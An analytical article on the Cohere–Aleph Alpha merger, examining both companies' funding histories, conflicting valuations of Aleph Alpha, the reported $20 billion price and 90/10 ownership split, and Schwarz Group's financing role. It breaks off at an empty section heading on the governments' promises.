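# The Cohere–Aleph Alpha merger agreement: terms and valuation

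## The two companies before the deal

Cohere is a Canadian company that builds large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and sells them to businesses and governments. Aleph Alpha is a smaller German company with a similar business. The two announced a plan to combine in April 2026 and signed a binding definitive agreement on 16 September 2026. Neither has published the agreement, and the most commonly quoted price, about $20 billion for the combined company, comes from press reports. Judging that price requires knowing what each company was worth and what it earned before the deal. Aleph Alpha's worth is unclear because its published valuations differ by a factor of about five.

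Both companies sell what they call sovereign AI, which a state or organisation can run under its own law and control without depending on a foreign supplier. In practice, the customer decides where its data is stored and whose machines run the model. Much of the demand comes from governments and regulated industries that worry about relying on American cloud companies.

### Cohere

Aidan Gomez, Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019. Gomez, the chief executive, had worked at Google Brain, Google's AI research group at the time, and co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design underlying today's language models. Cohere's Command models generate text, and its Embed and Rerank models find relevant passages in a customer's own documents. Its workplace product, North, combines these models in software agents that carry out office tasks. When Cohere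 announced new funding in August 2025, it listed Royal Bank of Canada, Bell, Fujitsu, Oracle and the German software company SAP among the firms it worked with. SAP was also a shareholder in Aleph Alpha.

That August round, led by the Canadian venture firms Radical Ventures and Inovia Capital, raised $500 million at a valuation of $6.8 billion. A month later, the Business Development Bank of Canada and Nexxus Capital Management added $100 million, and the valuation rose to $7 billion, according to BetaKit's *Cohere’s valuation hits $7 billion USD following $100-million round extension*. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* reports that Cohere had raised around $1.6 billion since its founding.

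The usual measure of Cohere's business is annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscription contracts in force on a given date. Its reported ARR for 2025 was about $240 million, against a target of $200 million. BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR* attributes the figure to an investor memo that the broadcaster CNBC obtained in February 2026, and notes that Cohere declined to comment on it. CNBC also reported growth of more than 50% from each quarter to the next and gross margins of about 70%, so about 70 cents of each dollar of revenue remained after the direct cost of providing the service.

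Some coverage, including Deutscher's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (2026), treats the $240 million as revenue for the year. That can't be correct if the growth figure is right and refers to ARR. Growth of 50% a quarter to $240 million implies that ARR was about $47 million at the start of 2025 and that Cohere earned very roughly $120 million in revenue over the year.

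### How a private company gets a valuation

Cohere's $7 billion valuation is the price of one share in a funding round multiplied by the total number of shares, not an amount anyone paid for the whole company. A private company gets a market price only when somebody buys shares in it, usually in a funding round, whereas a listed company has one whenever the exchange is open.

An invented company has 80 shares, all owned by its founders. An investor agrees to pay $20 million for 20 new shares, or $1 million each. At that price, the original 80 shares are worth $80 million, which is the company's pre-money valuation. Adding the investor's $20 million gives a post-money valuation of $100 million. The founders now own 80 of the 100 shares, and this fall in their stake from 100% to 80% is called dilution. Their shares are still worth $80 million on paper, but that figure is based on the price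 one investor agreed to pay for 20 shares.

Suppose this company buys a smaller one in a share exchange, paying with its own shares instead of cash. The two sides agree that the smaller company is worth $25 million, so the buyer issues 25 new shares and gives them to the smaller company's owners in return for their old shares. Of the 125 shares that now exist, the buyer's owners hold 100 (80%) and the sellers hold 25 (20%). The split would be the same if the two sides had agreed on $200 million and $50 million, because it reflects only the ratio between the two values. Calculating dollar amounts also requires a value for the combined company. If a newspaper puts that value at $150 million, the sellers' 20% has an implied value of $30 million, an estimate that depends on the newspaper's figure being accurate.

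The same arithmetic probably explains the small rise in Cohere's valuation in September 2025. If the $6.8 billion was a post-money figure, adding $100 million at the same share price gives $6.9 billion, which fits the "about $7 billion" in Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025). If it was pre-money, the two instalments would have brought the total to $7.4 billion. The September investors therefore most likely paid about the same share price as the August investors.

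### Aleph Alpha's rise and change of course

Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, also in 2019. In April 2022 the company released Luminous, a model that worked with text and images in five languages. After ChatGPT came out seven months later, German politicians began to look for a domestic counterpart, and there were almost no other candidates. Bergen (2024), in *This German startup is Europe's best hope for developing AI advancement*, reports that Andrulis met frequently with the chancellor, Olaf Scholz. In November 2023 he stood beside the economy minister, Robert Habeck, to announce more than $500 million of new funding for the company, which had around 60 employees. Bergen also reports that Aleph Alpha's first investor, Ludwig Ensthaler, wondered whether it was a joke when the business newspaper Handelsblatt put Andrulis on its cover as the hope of all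 Europe.

The lead didn't last. The French rival Mistral raised €385 million a month after Aleph Alpha's announcement and reached a valuation of $6 billion by June 2024, while Luminous received no notable updates. People close to Aleph Alpha told Bergen that slow decisions had held it back. It had also turned down a financing offer from the chipmaker Intel and focused on domestic customers, who made up 90 to 95% of its business.

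Around the start of September 2024, Aleph Alpha stopped competing for the best general model and refocused its business on PhariaAI, software that lets companies and public offices run AI tools on any supplier's language model. "Just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model," Andrulis told Bergen. The government of Baden-Württemberg, its home state, was an early user of PhariaAI, and part of the government's system ran on a model from Mistral.

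Aleph Alpha kept doing research and building models, but by 2026 its main value to a buyer was its position with the German state. Aleph Alpha (2025) listed multi-year framework contracts with the Federal Employment Agency and with BWI, the IT provider of the German armed forces.

### New managers and a dominant shareholder

The same July 2025 announcement introduced Reto Spörri as co-chief executive alongside Andrulis, and Ilhan Scheer, from the consultancy Accenture, as chief growth officer. Spörri had run Lidl's online business and held a senior post at Schwarz Digits. Both businesses belong to Schwarz Group, which owns the Lidl and Kaufland supermarkets and was already one of Aleph Alpha's largest shareholders.

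In October 2025 Andrulis stepped down as chief executive with immediate effect. According to heise's *Upheaval at Aleph Alpha*, the press release included no statement from Andrulis, and Handelsblatt reported that Spörri would still be paid by Schwarz Group on top of the Aleph Alpha salary. Scheer joined Spörri at the head of the company in January 2026. Andrulis was supposed to chair the advisory board but never took up the post.

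The new management then cut around 50 jobs. The company confirmed the cuts in mid-January, after weeks of press speculation. *Aleph Alpha cuts around 50 jobs* (Nemitz, 2026) reports that it wanted to concentrate on the areas with the most potential for growth. Aleph Alpha had over 300 employees the previous summer, so perhaps one in six lost their jobs.

Soon afterwards Schwarz Group announced that it would buy the shares of Bosch Ventures, the venture arm of the engineering company Bosch. *Schwarz Group secures more power at Aleph Alpha*, published by heise, cites WirtschaftsWoche figures that put Schwarz Group's stake at just under 14% in mid-January and Bosch's at around 6%. Together these make the "about 20%" that most accounts of the deal give for Schwarz Group. The Decoder put the group's stake at around 20% as early as mid-2025, which is hard to reconcile with WirtschaftsWoche's more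 specific figures. Schwarz Group also had more influence than its stake suggests, because it had held veto rights on certain questions since it first invested. Andrulis, who no longer had any role in the company, was still the largest single shareholder, with 28%.

### What the half-billion round contained

Aleph Alpha (2023) presented its November 2023 funding round as an investment of more than half a billion dollars. The journalist Thomas Knüwer questioned this in June 2024, and the next month the company confirmed a total of €470 million in three parts, according to The Decoder's *German AI startup Aleph Alpha breaks down $500 million investment package* (2024). Investors paid €110 million for shares. Another €300 million was research funding, which Bergen describes as a ten-year grant from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, set up by the billionaire behind Schwarz Group. The remaining €60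 million consisted of commitments to place orders.

Less than a quarter of the package was equity. Orders are future sales, so a company that counts them as funding will count the same money again as revenue. The €300 million for research went to Aleph Alpha Research, a separate organisation owned by a non-profit foundation. Aleph Alpha has an exclusive licence to commercialise the results. Based on that description, a buyer of Aleph Alpha would get the licence but no direct claim on the research money.

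The company's accounts support this breakdown. Aleph Alpha's consolidated balance sheet, *Konzernbilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, shows a capital reserve of €138.5 million at the end of 2024. German companies use this reserve to record what shareholders pay above the face value of their shares. Before the 2023 round, the company had raised about €5 million and then €23 million, both in 2021 according to *23 million euros for Aleph Alpha* (Münster, 2021). Adding the €110 million of equity from the 2023 round brings the total to about €138 million.

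This mostly explains the conflicting totals for Aleph Alpha's funding. Deutscher gives about $126 million of venture funding. That equals €110 million at the exchange rate in the same article (€500 million to $573 million), so the figure almost certainly covers only the equity from 2023. Other reported totals exceed $600 million. They must include the research grant and the orders, and even then they look high, because the 2021 rounds and the whole 2023 package add up to about €498 million, or some $570 million at that rate.

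### Revenue and losses

Aleph Alpha's sales forecasts have a mixed record. For 2023 it projected €5.9 million and took in just under €1 million. For 2024 it told investors to expect €20 million, and for 2025 €70 million, according to documents that Bergen cites. The consolidated accounts give the outcome for both years:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €31.0 million | €41.5 million |
| Other operating income | €9.5 million | €0.4 million |
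| Purchased services | €9.8 million | €16.0 million |
| Staff costs | €13.0 million | €32.0 million |
| Net loss | €2.1 million | €34.1 million |
| Bank balances at year-end | €92.8 million | €67.8 million |

The latest revenue figure on record is €41.5 million for 2025, a third more than the year before but well short of the €70 million forecast. Staff costs more than doubled in the same year, and the other operating income that had kept the 2024 loss small almost disappeared. The company was in no immediate danger, because it had no bank debt and its cash would have lasted more than two years at the rate it used cash in 2025. It also did not depend directly on subsidies. The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), the company's entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, lists no public grants above €10,000 for 2025.

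### A valuation of €2.7 billion, or a fifth of that

The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin*, from April 2026, gives the high figure for Aleph Alpha's last valuation, around €2.7 billion after the November 2023 round, but names no source for it. Aleph Alpha had not disclosed a valuation by September 2024, when Bergen looked into the matter. The chair of its board, Andre Retterath, said the round's unusual structure made one difficult to calculate.

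All the other evidence points to a valuation well below €2.7 billion. A person with access to the term sheet, the summary of conditions that investors sign before the full contract, told Knüwer that the new investors got about 20% of the shares for about $100 million. The Decoder puts the resulting valuation at $500 million to $625 million. In October 2025 Handelsblatt put the most recent valuation at around half a billion euros, according to heise. The shareholdings also suggest a lower figure. At €2.7 billion, an investment of €110 million would have bought 4% of the company, yet Schwarz Group and Bosch, which both became shareholders in that round, together held about 20% in January 2026. A 20% stake at that valuation would have cost €540 million, more than the entire package including the research grant.

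Aleph Alpha's balance sheet provides another estimate of its value. During 2025 its share capital rose by €405, to €57,977, and its capital reserve by €4.25 million. If this was an ordinary sale of new shares, it raised €4.25 million for 0.7% of the company, which implies a total value of about €609 million. This estimate is weak evidence on its own, because the transaction was small, its terms are unknown, and shares for employees or a payment left over from an earlier round could distort the result. But it is close to the other low estimates. At a valuation of €2.7 billion, the same stake would have cost nearly €19 million.

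The best figure for Aleph Alpha's last valuation is therefore €500 million to €600 million. The choice of figure matters in a share exchange. With Cohere valued at $7 billion, Aleph Alpha accounts for 8 or 9% of the two companies' combined value, whereas a valuation of €2.7 billion would put its share at about 30%.

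## The April 2026 plan: reported price and ownership split

On 24 April 2026, Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced in Berlin that they planned to combine, but they did not disclose a price or an ownership split. By the end of the day, newspapers had reported that the combined company would be valued at about $20 billion, with Cohere's shareholders owning about 90% and Aleph Alpha's about 10%. On those terms, Aleph Alpha's owners would hold shares worth about $2 billion, roughly three times the most likely figure for the company's last valuation. The ownership split is more informative than the $20 billion value because the two sides had to negotiate it, while the value seems to come from a funding round that had not yet happened.

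### The announcement

Aidan Gomez presented the plan at a press conference with the German and Canadian digital ministers, Karsten Wildberger and Evan Solomon. TechCrunch's *Why Cohere is merging with Aleph Alpha* notes that Aleph Alpha's two co-chief executives were not on stage. Its co-founder Samuel Weinbach appeared instead, along with Rolf Schumann of Schwarz Group, which owned about a fifth of Aleph Alpha.

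Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), the full joint release, announces a "plan to join forces" and describes a combined entity that still needed approval from shareholders and authorities. The only sum it gives for any part of the deal is the €500 million (about $600 million) that Schwarz Group companies intended to commit to Cohere's next funding round, the Series E. Cohere (2026) published a shorter version on its website that omits the sentence about approvals. Neither text contains the word "merger" or "acquisition".

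Press reports described the deal as more settled. Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) reported for the news agency Reuters that Cohere had agreed to buy Aleph Alpha at an undisclosed price. But the companies didn't sign their definitive agreement until 16 September, almost five months later. Until then, they could still change the terms behind the April numbers, and outsiders can't check whether they did.

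### Where the numbers come from

Nearly every article about the deal gives the $20 billion figure, which comes from two newspapers, the Financial Times and Handelsblatt. The Financial Times' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree $20bn transatlantic AI tie-up* gives it without naming a source and adds that both companies declined to comment on the financial details. Handelsblatt broke the news of the deal. BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany’s Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play* and ITPro's *Cohere's Aleph Alpha merger could create a transatlantic sovereign AI powerhouse* credit the Financial Times, while The Next Web credits Handelsblatt and calls the number an estimate.

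TechCrunch, citing Handelsblatt, reported that the Series E term sheet put the valuation at around $20 billion. If that's right, the figure began as the valuation at which Schwarz Group would invest in Cohere, not as the sum of separate appraisals of the two companies.

The tenth of the combined company that goes to Aleph Alpha's owners is worth about $2 billion under either of two readings of the $20 billion term-sheet valuation. If the $20 billion is a post-money figure that includes $600 million from Schwarz Group, the two companies are together worth $19.4 billion and Aleph Alpha's tenth is worth $1.94 billion. A larger round would lower that slightly. If the $20 billion is the value of Cohere alone, it represents nine tenths of the combined company, which is then worth $22.2 billion, and Aleph Alpha's owners get $2.2 billion.

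The 90/10 split comes from a single source, Handelsblatt. Mukherjee and Ersen attributed it to the newspaper in their first Reuters dispatch, as did Mukherjee and Pasquini in a later version, so Reuters had probably not confirmed it independently. Other articles dropped the attribution. *Cohere Acquires Aleph Alpha* (Patience, 2026), an analyst's note from the research firm Futurum, stated the split as fact three days later.

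### One share for every nine

The Financial Times also reported, citing two people familiar with the terms, that Aleph Alpha's shareholders would get one Cohere share for every nine shares they held. This ratio looks like independent support for the split. The Decoder gives the same ratio and credits it to CNBC.

Taken literally, this ratio doesn't produce 10% except by coincidence. Call the number of existing Cohere shares *C* and the number of Aleph Alpha shares *A*. Cohere would issue *A*/9 new shares, and Aleph Alpha's owners would then hold this fraction of the combined company:

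(*A*/9) / (*C* + *A*/9) = *A* / (9*C* + *A*)

That equals one tenth only when *A* and *C* are the same, so the two companies would need equal numbers of shares.

Aleph Alpha almost certainly has too few shares for a literal one-for-nine exchange to give its owners 10% of the combined company. Its accounts show share capital of €57,977 at the end of 2025. Because it is a GmbH, the usual German form of private limited company, each share must have a face value in whole euros, so it had at most 57,977 shares. Exchanging them one for nine would give its owners about 6,440 Cohere shares. For those to make up 10% of the combined company, Cohere would need to have only 57,977 shares, each worth some $120,000 at its $7 billion valuation. Companies that raise venture capital and pay staff partly in shares usually have many millions. If Cohere had 100 million (an invented number), Aleph Alpha's owners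 would get 0.006% of the combined company, worth about $1.3 million.

The ratio makes sense if the nine shares belong to Cohere's owners. Cohere would issue one new share to Aleph Alpha's owners for every nine existing Cohere shares, giving them one share in ten and producing the 90/10 split. With the same hypothetical 100 million shares, Cohere would issue about 11.1 million new ones, or about 190 for each Aleph Alpha share. Most likely the two people were describing the split and the wording changed before publication. Aleph Alpha could also split its shares before the exchange until it had as many as Cohere, which would again give its owners 10%, but no outlet reported such a step.

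So the Financial Times probably confirmed Handelsblatt's split, though in garbled form. It is uncertain how much evidence this adds, since the same people may have talked to both newspapers.

### What each side would get

At a $20 billion valuation, the split gives Cohere's shareholders $18 billion of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's shareholders $2 billion. Whether Aleph Alpha's owners gained depends on which earlier valuation of Aleph Alpha one accepts. The table converts euros to dollars at about $1.15 per euro.

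| | Last valuation | Implied value in the deal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | $7 billion | $18 billion | 2.6 times |
| Aleph Alpha, at the €2.7 billion in The Next Web | about $3 billion | $2 billion | down by a third |
| Aleph Alpha, at €500–600 million | about $0.6–0.7 billion | $2 billion | about 3 to 3.5 times |

On The Next Web's figures, the $20 billion total exceeds the two companies' previous valuations combined, but only Cohere gains. Its value would rise by a factor of 2.6, while Aleph Alpha's owners would lose about a third, because they would get 10% of the total instead of the 30% that the previous valuations implied. The Next Web is therefore wrong to call the $20 billion a meaningful premium over the last valuation of both companies.

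The claim holds if the lower valuation is used. The Financial Times puts Aleph Alpha's 2023 valuation at roughly €500 million, in line with most of the other evidence. With that starting value for Aleph Alpha, both companies' valuations rose, and Aleph Alpha's rose slightly more.

The ownership split also implies a value for Aleph Alpha without relying on the $20 billion figure. Owners who accept 10% of the combined company are valuing Aleph Alpha at one ninth of Cohere. With Cohere at $7 billion, that is about $780 million (€680 million), somewhat above Aleph Alpha's likely last valuation and about a quarter of €2.7 billion. Shareholders who had really paid prices based on €2.7 billion would have had to accept a very large cut relative to Cohere, and no shareholder revolt has been reported.

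Aleph Alpha would have received more than 10% if the split had followed revenue or headcount. Its 2025 revenue of €41.5 million, about $48 million, is 17% of the total when added to Cohere's $240 million of ARR. Its share of actual revenue was higher still, because Cohere's ARR was roughly twice its revenue for the year. The 90/10 split is therefore not a rough match for the two companies' revenues, contrary to what the investment newsletter hightechinvesting supposes in *Aleph Alpha & Cohere*. By headcount, Aleph Alpha's share would have been about a third, with 250 people according to TechCrunch against the 500 or more that BetaKit gives for Cohere. A likely reason for the lower 10% is that Cohere was growing faster. Aleph Alpha's revenue rose by a third in 2025, while Cohere's ARR almost quadrupled.

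If the $2 billion were divided among Aleph Alpha's shareholders in proportion to their holdings, Schwarz Group's 20% would become 2% of the combined company, worth about $400 million. Jonas Andrulis would get about $560 million if he still had the 28% he held in January. Investors in start-ups often negotiate a right to be paid before the founders when the company is sold, and such terms could change both amounts.

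### Can anything justify $20 billion?

The companies' earlier valuations add up to $10 billion with the high figure for Aleph Alpha and to less than $8 billion with the low one. That leaves $10 billion to $12 billion of the reported price unexplained.

Revenue growth is the best candidate to explain the rise in Cohere's valuation. Patience gives Cohere's ARR as $62 million at the close of 2024 and $240 million in 2025, or about 40% growth per quarter. (CNBC's figure of more than 50% would require a lower starting point.) At a steady 40%, ARR was around $170 million at the end of September 2025, when investors valued Cohere at $7 billion, or 41 times ARR. Another quarter of 40% growth after December would have brought ARR to roughly $340 million by the end of March 2026. At the same multiple of 41, Cohere would be worth just under $14 billion.

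If revenue growth didn't slow over the winter, it could explain about $7 billion of the $11 billion increase in Cohere's implied value. The remaining $4 billion would have to come from investors paying more for each dollar of revenue than they had seven months earlier.

The $20 billion combined valuation is 83 times Cohere's 2025 ARR. This slightly overstates the multiple because it divides the value of two companies by the revenue of one. Cohere's own $18 billion is 75 times its ARR, and Aleph Alpha's $2 billion is about 42 times its revenue. For Cohere's multiple to fall to 10 with no change in its value, its ARR would have to reach $1.8 billion, which would take a year and a half at 40% growth per quarter or six years at 40% per year. Whether the valuation is justified depends mostly on which growth rate is closer to the truth, and TechCrunch is right that the combined revenue alone isn't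 enough to judge it.

Goldman (2026), in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*, notes that the French company Mistral, which also offers customers independence from American suppliers, was valued at $14 billion in September 2025 in a round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. The $20 billion figure for Cohere and Aleph Alpha looks less strange by comparison, although Mistral's valuation also comes from a funding round and has the same weaknesses.

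In their joint release, the companies cite a McKinsey projection that AI services will become a market of more than $1 trillion a year, with sovereign AI needs making up nearly $600 billion of it. ITPro reports that the projection is for 2030. One percent of $600 billion would be $6 billion a year, 25 times Cohere's 2025 ARR, and a company with that revenue could easily be worth $20 billion. But the projection doesn't indicate whether Cohere will get one percent or a tenth of one percent.

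Patience doubts that the demand will last, because part of it comes from the Trump administration's trade tensions and commercial customers ultimately choose on capability and cost. According to the note, a supplier needs sovereignty to sell to European governments at all, but sovereignty is unlikely to sustain growth unless the product is also competitive. TechCrunch and The Next Web both raise the possibility that European buyers won't consider a company run from Toronto sovereign enough.

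Aleph Alpha does help with the European part. A source familiar with the plans told The Decoder that its contracts with Germany's digital ministry and the state of Baden-Württemberg were a major draw for Cohere. Gomez also praised Aleph Alpha's work on small models and European languages as complementary to Cohere's. Patience sees a fit between Cohere's models and PhariaAI, Aleph Alpha's software for running AI on a customer's own machines. But these attractions can hardly account for $10 billion of extra value when the business is so small and loses money.

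If the figure came from the expected funding round, the round can't be used to justify it either. The new cash would cover only $600 million of the gap. The round matters more as a test of the price, because outside investors would have to decide whether to pay the same amount. Cohere announced the round in October, at a valuation of $20.5 billion.

### Why a price in shares is weaker evidence

If Cohere had paid $2 billion in cash for Aleph Alpha, the figure would be hard to dispute. Cohere would have given up money it could have spent elsewhere, and it would have borne the whole loss if it had overpaid. The sellers would also know how much they had received, whatever happened to Cohere afterwards.

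A share exchange sets only the ratio at which shares are swapped, so neither side has much reason to resist a flattering total valuation. A high figure makes the existing stakes of Cohere's shareholders look more valuable and lets Aleph Alpha's investors report a gain on a company that had missed its forecasts. It also helps with hiring, since employees who receive shares care about their stated value.

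The ratio is better evidence because each additional percent for Aleph Alpha's owners is a percent less for Cohere's. But Schwarz Group was a large shareholder in Aleph Alpha and was about to become one in Cohere, so it had less reason than Andrulis or SAP to push for a higher share, though SAP already worked with Cohere.

Schwarz Group's $600 million investment would be in cash, so it is the only evidence for the $20 billion valuation that doesn't depend on an exchange of shares. It is weak evidence, because $600 million would buy only about 3% of the company at that valuation. The companies called the commitment "structured financing", so it may come with terms that ordinary shareholders don't get. According to the Financial Times, it also includes research funding, in which case only part of the $600 million would buy shares.

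### Merger or acquisition

Cohere's executives used language that fits both a purchase and a merger. François Chadwick, the chief financial officer, told Reuters that Cohere was "bringing Aleph Alpha into Cohere" and would "merge the two entities". The first phrase describes a purchase, while the second could mean a legal merger, in which two companies become one, or just combining their staff and products. Gomez called the deal "this merger" in Berlin.

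There are reasons to call the deal a merger. Aleph Alpha's shareholders would become part-owners of the new company instead of being paid in cash. Cohere promised a second headquarters in Germany, and Gomez said that it would become a Canadian-German company. ITPro quotes Thomas Hutton, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who considers the deal technically an acquisition but expects the two sides to share power. In his view, Cohere contributes the engineering and commercial leadership, while the German side, mainly Schwarz Group, supplies capital and political backing.

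Most of the press called the deal a purchase. A person familiar with it told BetaKit that Cohere, as the larger company, was buying Aleph Alpha, whatever the two said in public. Tech.eu's *Aleph Alpha to be acquired by Cohere* also called it an acquisition, and The Next Web described "a Cohere acquisition of Aleph Alpha, dressed in the language of merger". But SiliconANGLE's *AI startups Cohere, Aleph Alpha to merge with $600M in new funding* (2026) reported that the companies intended to merge, and Goldman described a strategic partnership.

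The deal looks more like a purchase, since Cohere keeps its name, chief executive and main headquarters in Toronto, and its shareholders end up with nine tenths of the company. Hutton may still be right about shared power, but that power can't come from votes, because Schwarz Group would hold only about 5%, with 2% from the exchange and roughly 3% from investing $600 million. Any real influence would have to come from special rights in the financing, or from Cohere's dependence on the group as a supplier and customer.

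The newsletter hightechinvesting goes further, calling the deal an emergency sale and arguing that German politicians and media preferred the word "Fusion" (merger) because "Übernahme" (takeover) sounds like capitulation. The point about wording is probably partly right. Gomez said of Cohere in June 2025 that it was "not for sale" and "I think acquisition is failure", so it's easy to see why a seller would prefer another word. But Aleph Alpha was not about to run out of cash, and the reported terms valued it above its last funding round. It had lost the race to become a German OpenAI well before April, and selling to a larger company while it still had money was a reasonable choice.

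The 90% allotted to Cohere's shareholders is not all Canadian-owned, because those shareholders include Nvidia, AMD, Oracle and other American companies. The Next Web makes a common mistake in calling it "90% Canadian ownership". BetaKit's source made the narrower claim that Cohere would stay majority Canadian-owned. For that to be true of the combined company, Canadians must have owned at least 56% of Cohere before the exchange, and more than that once the Series E investors received their shares.

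## Schwarz Group's financing and the two governments' support

Schwarz Group's promised €500 million was the only cash behind the $20 billion valuation in April, but neither Schwarz nor Cohere has disclosed how much of it would buy shares. Schwarz also had other reasons to want the deal. It owned a fifth of Aleph Alpha and intended to host the combined company's products on its own cloud. The Canadian and German governments encouraged the deal. Germany reportedly planned to become a major customer, but the April announcement included no new government contract.

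### The form of the €500 million

The joint release from Schwarz Digits, the group's digital division, is inconsistent about how firm the promise was. In the summary, the companies of Schwarz Group "commit" the money, but in the main text they "intend to" back Cohere's Series E as lead investor, with a "structured financing commitment". A lead investor usually negotiates a round's terms, and the other investors then join on similar terms.

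Structured financing has no fixed meaning. Schwarz Group could buy shares in instalments that depend on sales targets, or provide convertible debt, a loan that the lender can later turn into shares. Part of the sum could also be a research grant, a software order or free computing time. An investor who pays €500 million for ordinary shares accepts the stated valuation and loses money if it proves too high. A lender who can choose between repayment and shares takes much less risk, so it can more easily agree to a high valuation.

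Accounts conflict over what Schwarz Group's half-billion commitment covers. The Financial Times reported that it includes research funding. But heise's *AI Collaboration*, a report from the Berlin press conference, describes it as an investment separate from the group's other contributions. Rolf Schumann, co-chief executive of Schwarz Digits, listed these as computing capacity, cloud services and research. Mukherjee and Ersen reported that Cohere's chief financial officer, François Chadwick, declined to give Reuters details of the round beyond its rough timing.

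The new $600 million commitment may not all be used to buy shares. In Aleph Alpha's 2023 round, in which Schwarz Group also invested, less than a quarter of the package was. At the same proportion, about $140 million of the new commitment would buy shares, or 0.7% of a $20 billion company, compared with 2.9% if the full amount did.

*'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that Schwarz Group was leading the October round after committing $600 million earlier, and adds that Cohere declined to say how much investors had committed in total. The German news agency dpa first ran a headline saying that Schwarz Group had invested "billions". It then issued a correction, carried by BÖRSE ONLINE, because nobody had disclosed how much each investor had contributed. The type of financing, the price per share and the payment dates are still unknown.

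The group could afford the investment. Schwarz Digits' *Jahresabschluss zum 28. Februar 2026*, the division's annual accounts, shows that its equity rose from €439 million to €2.55 billion in a year. Eight weeks before the announcement, it held €1.72 billion in current assets, mostly cash or items a company expects to turn into cash soon.

### Whether the money depended on the merger

The joint release says the merger is subject to approvals but doesn't say the same of the financing, which it describes as an investment in Cohere. But its summary also presents the money as a way to speed up the German-Canadian venture, and SiliconANGLE described it as funding for the combined company. The contract could contain a condition on the financing that neither side has mentioned.

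The merger probably depended on Schwarz Group more than the group's investment depended on the merger. The group had veto rights on certain questions at Aleph Alpha, a seat on its supervisory board and one of its former managers as co-chief executive. It could probably have stopped a sale it disliked, and heise's report from Berlin concludes that the deal would likely not have happened without Schwarz Digits. The group led the Series E in October, six weeks after the two companies had signed their definitive agreement, but that timing does not show whether its investment was conditional on the merger.

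### STACKIT and Schwarz Group's own use of AI

Schwarz Digits' cloud service, STACKIT, rents out computing power and storage. The group promoted it mainly on its independence from American cloud companies, and wants to become the Amazon Web Services of Europe, according to Hemmadi (2026) in *Cohere’s Aleph Alpha deal sets the stage for a major sovereign AI battle*. Under the April plan, the combined company would offer its AI on STACKIT, so a German ministry or bank could use Cohere's models without sending data to an American provider. In October, Christian Müller, the other co-chief executive of Schwarz Digits, still described building Cohere's models directly into STACKIT as a goal, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert groß in KI-Start-up Cohere*.

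Neither company has published a hosting contract, a minimum purchase or a price. Chadwick promised Reuters only that Cohere would work with "European infrastructure", which allows for other suppliers. STACKIT is also open to other companies. Schwarz Digits' *Archive Press Information* lists a September 2026 announcement that it was adding the German software company Celonis and the American data company Snowflake.

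STACKIT needs large customers. Schwarz Digits Cloud's *Jahresabschluss zum 28. Februar 2026*, the accounts of the company that runs it, shows liabilities rising from €60.5 million to €209.1 million in a year. Losses in excess of the owners' capital rose from €40.7 million to about €150 million, so the company probably lost more than €100 million that year. Payments received for future services also rose, from €2.8 million to €33.6 million, which is a sign of growth. The company's fixed assets were only €1.6 million, so the servers and buildings must belong to someone else, presumably other companies in the group. Any profit from hosting Cohere could therefore go to several companies within Schwarz Group.

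The group is also a customer of Aleph Alpha. Schwarz Group (2026) reported using Aleph Alpha's technology to draft contracts, screen legal texts and compare documents, and was working on software agents for longer tasks. The group has not disclosed what it pays. The 2023 investors had promised €60 million of orders, and Aleph Alpha's revenue for 2024 and 2025 totaled €72.5 million. If all those orders counted toward revenue in those two years, they made up more than four fifths of it. The share may be much smaller, but some of the revenue Cohere is acquiring came from Aleph Alpha's own shareholders and is weak evidence of demand from anyone else.

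### What price Schwarz Group would want

As a shareholder of Aleph Alpha, Schwarz Group would want Aleph Alpha's shareholders to get more than 10% of the combined company. Each extra percentage point would give the group a fifth of a point, worth $40 million at a $20 billion valuation. That is small next to a $600 million investment and a possible hosting business, so the group had little reason to risk the deal for a larger share.

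As an investor in Cohere, it would want a low valuation, because the same money then buys more shares. Its existing stake pulls the other way, since a high valuation means less dilution by the new investors. To see which effect is larger, call the combined company's pre-money valuation *V*, the total new money *R*, Schwarz Group's part of that money *I*, and the fraction of the company it already owns *a*. After the round it owns this fraction:

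(*aV* + *I*) / (*V* + *R*)

The fraction rises with *V* only if *a* is greater than *I*/*R*. A higher valuation gives an existing owner a larger stake only if its share of the new money is smaller than its existing share of the company. Schwarz Group would own about 2% through Aleph Alpha. Even if the round reached $5 billion, the upper limit that Bloomberg reported in October, the group's $600 million would be 12% of the new money. If all $600 million went into shares, the group would end up with 4% at a valuation of $20 billion and 5.3% at $10 billion. It should therefore have argued for a lower valuation.

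Schwarz Group can accept a high price more easily because it is also a supplier to Cohere, and what matters most to a supplier is that Cohere has plenty of money to spend. If Cohere later spent $300 million on STACKIT and Schwarz Group earned a 20% profit on it (both numbers are invented), the group would get $60 million back, cutting the effective cost of its investment by a tenth. If the group provided part of the €500 million as computing time, its cost would also be lower than the stated amount whenever it had spare capacity.

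Schwarz Group's acceptance of a $20 billion valuation is weaker evidence of what the shares are worth than acceptance by an investor with no other business with Cohere would be. Such an investor would have to recover its money from the shares alone, while Schwarz Group could also earn money from hosting or protect itself through the terms of the financing. As a buyer, however, Schwarz Group still had an interest in a lower price.

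The group also increased its Aleph Alpha stake at a good time. It announced the purchase of Bosch's roughly 6% on 28 January 2026. heise's *A political marriage*, which relays Handelsblatt's reporting, dates the start of talks between Cohere and Aleph Alpha to the beginning of that year. Bosch's stake was worth €30–36 million at the last likely valuation of €500–600 million. The reported April terms imply a value of about $120 million, or a little over €100 million. Schwarz Group did not disclose what it paid, and Bosch may have known about the talks too.

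### What the governments promised

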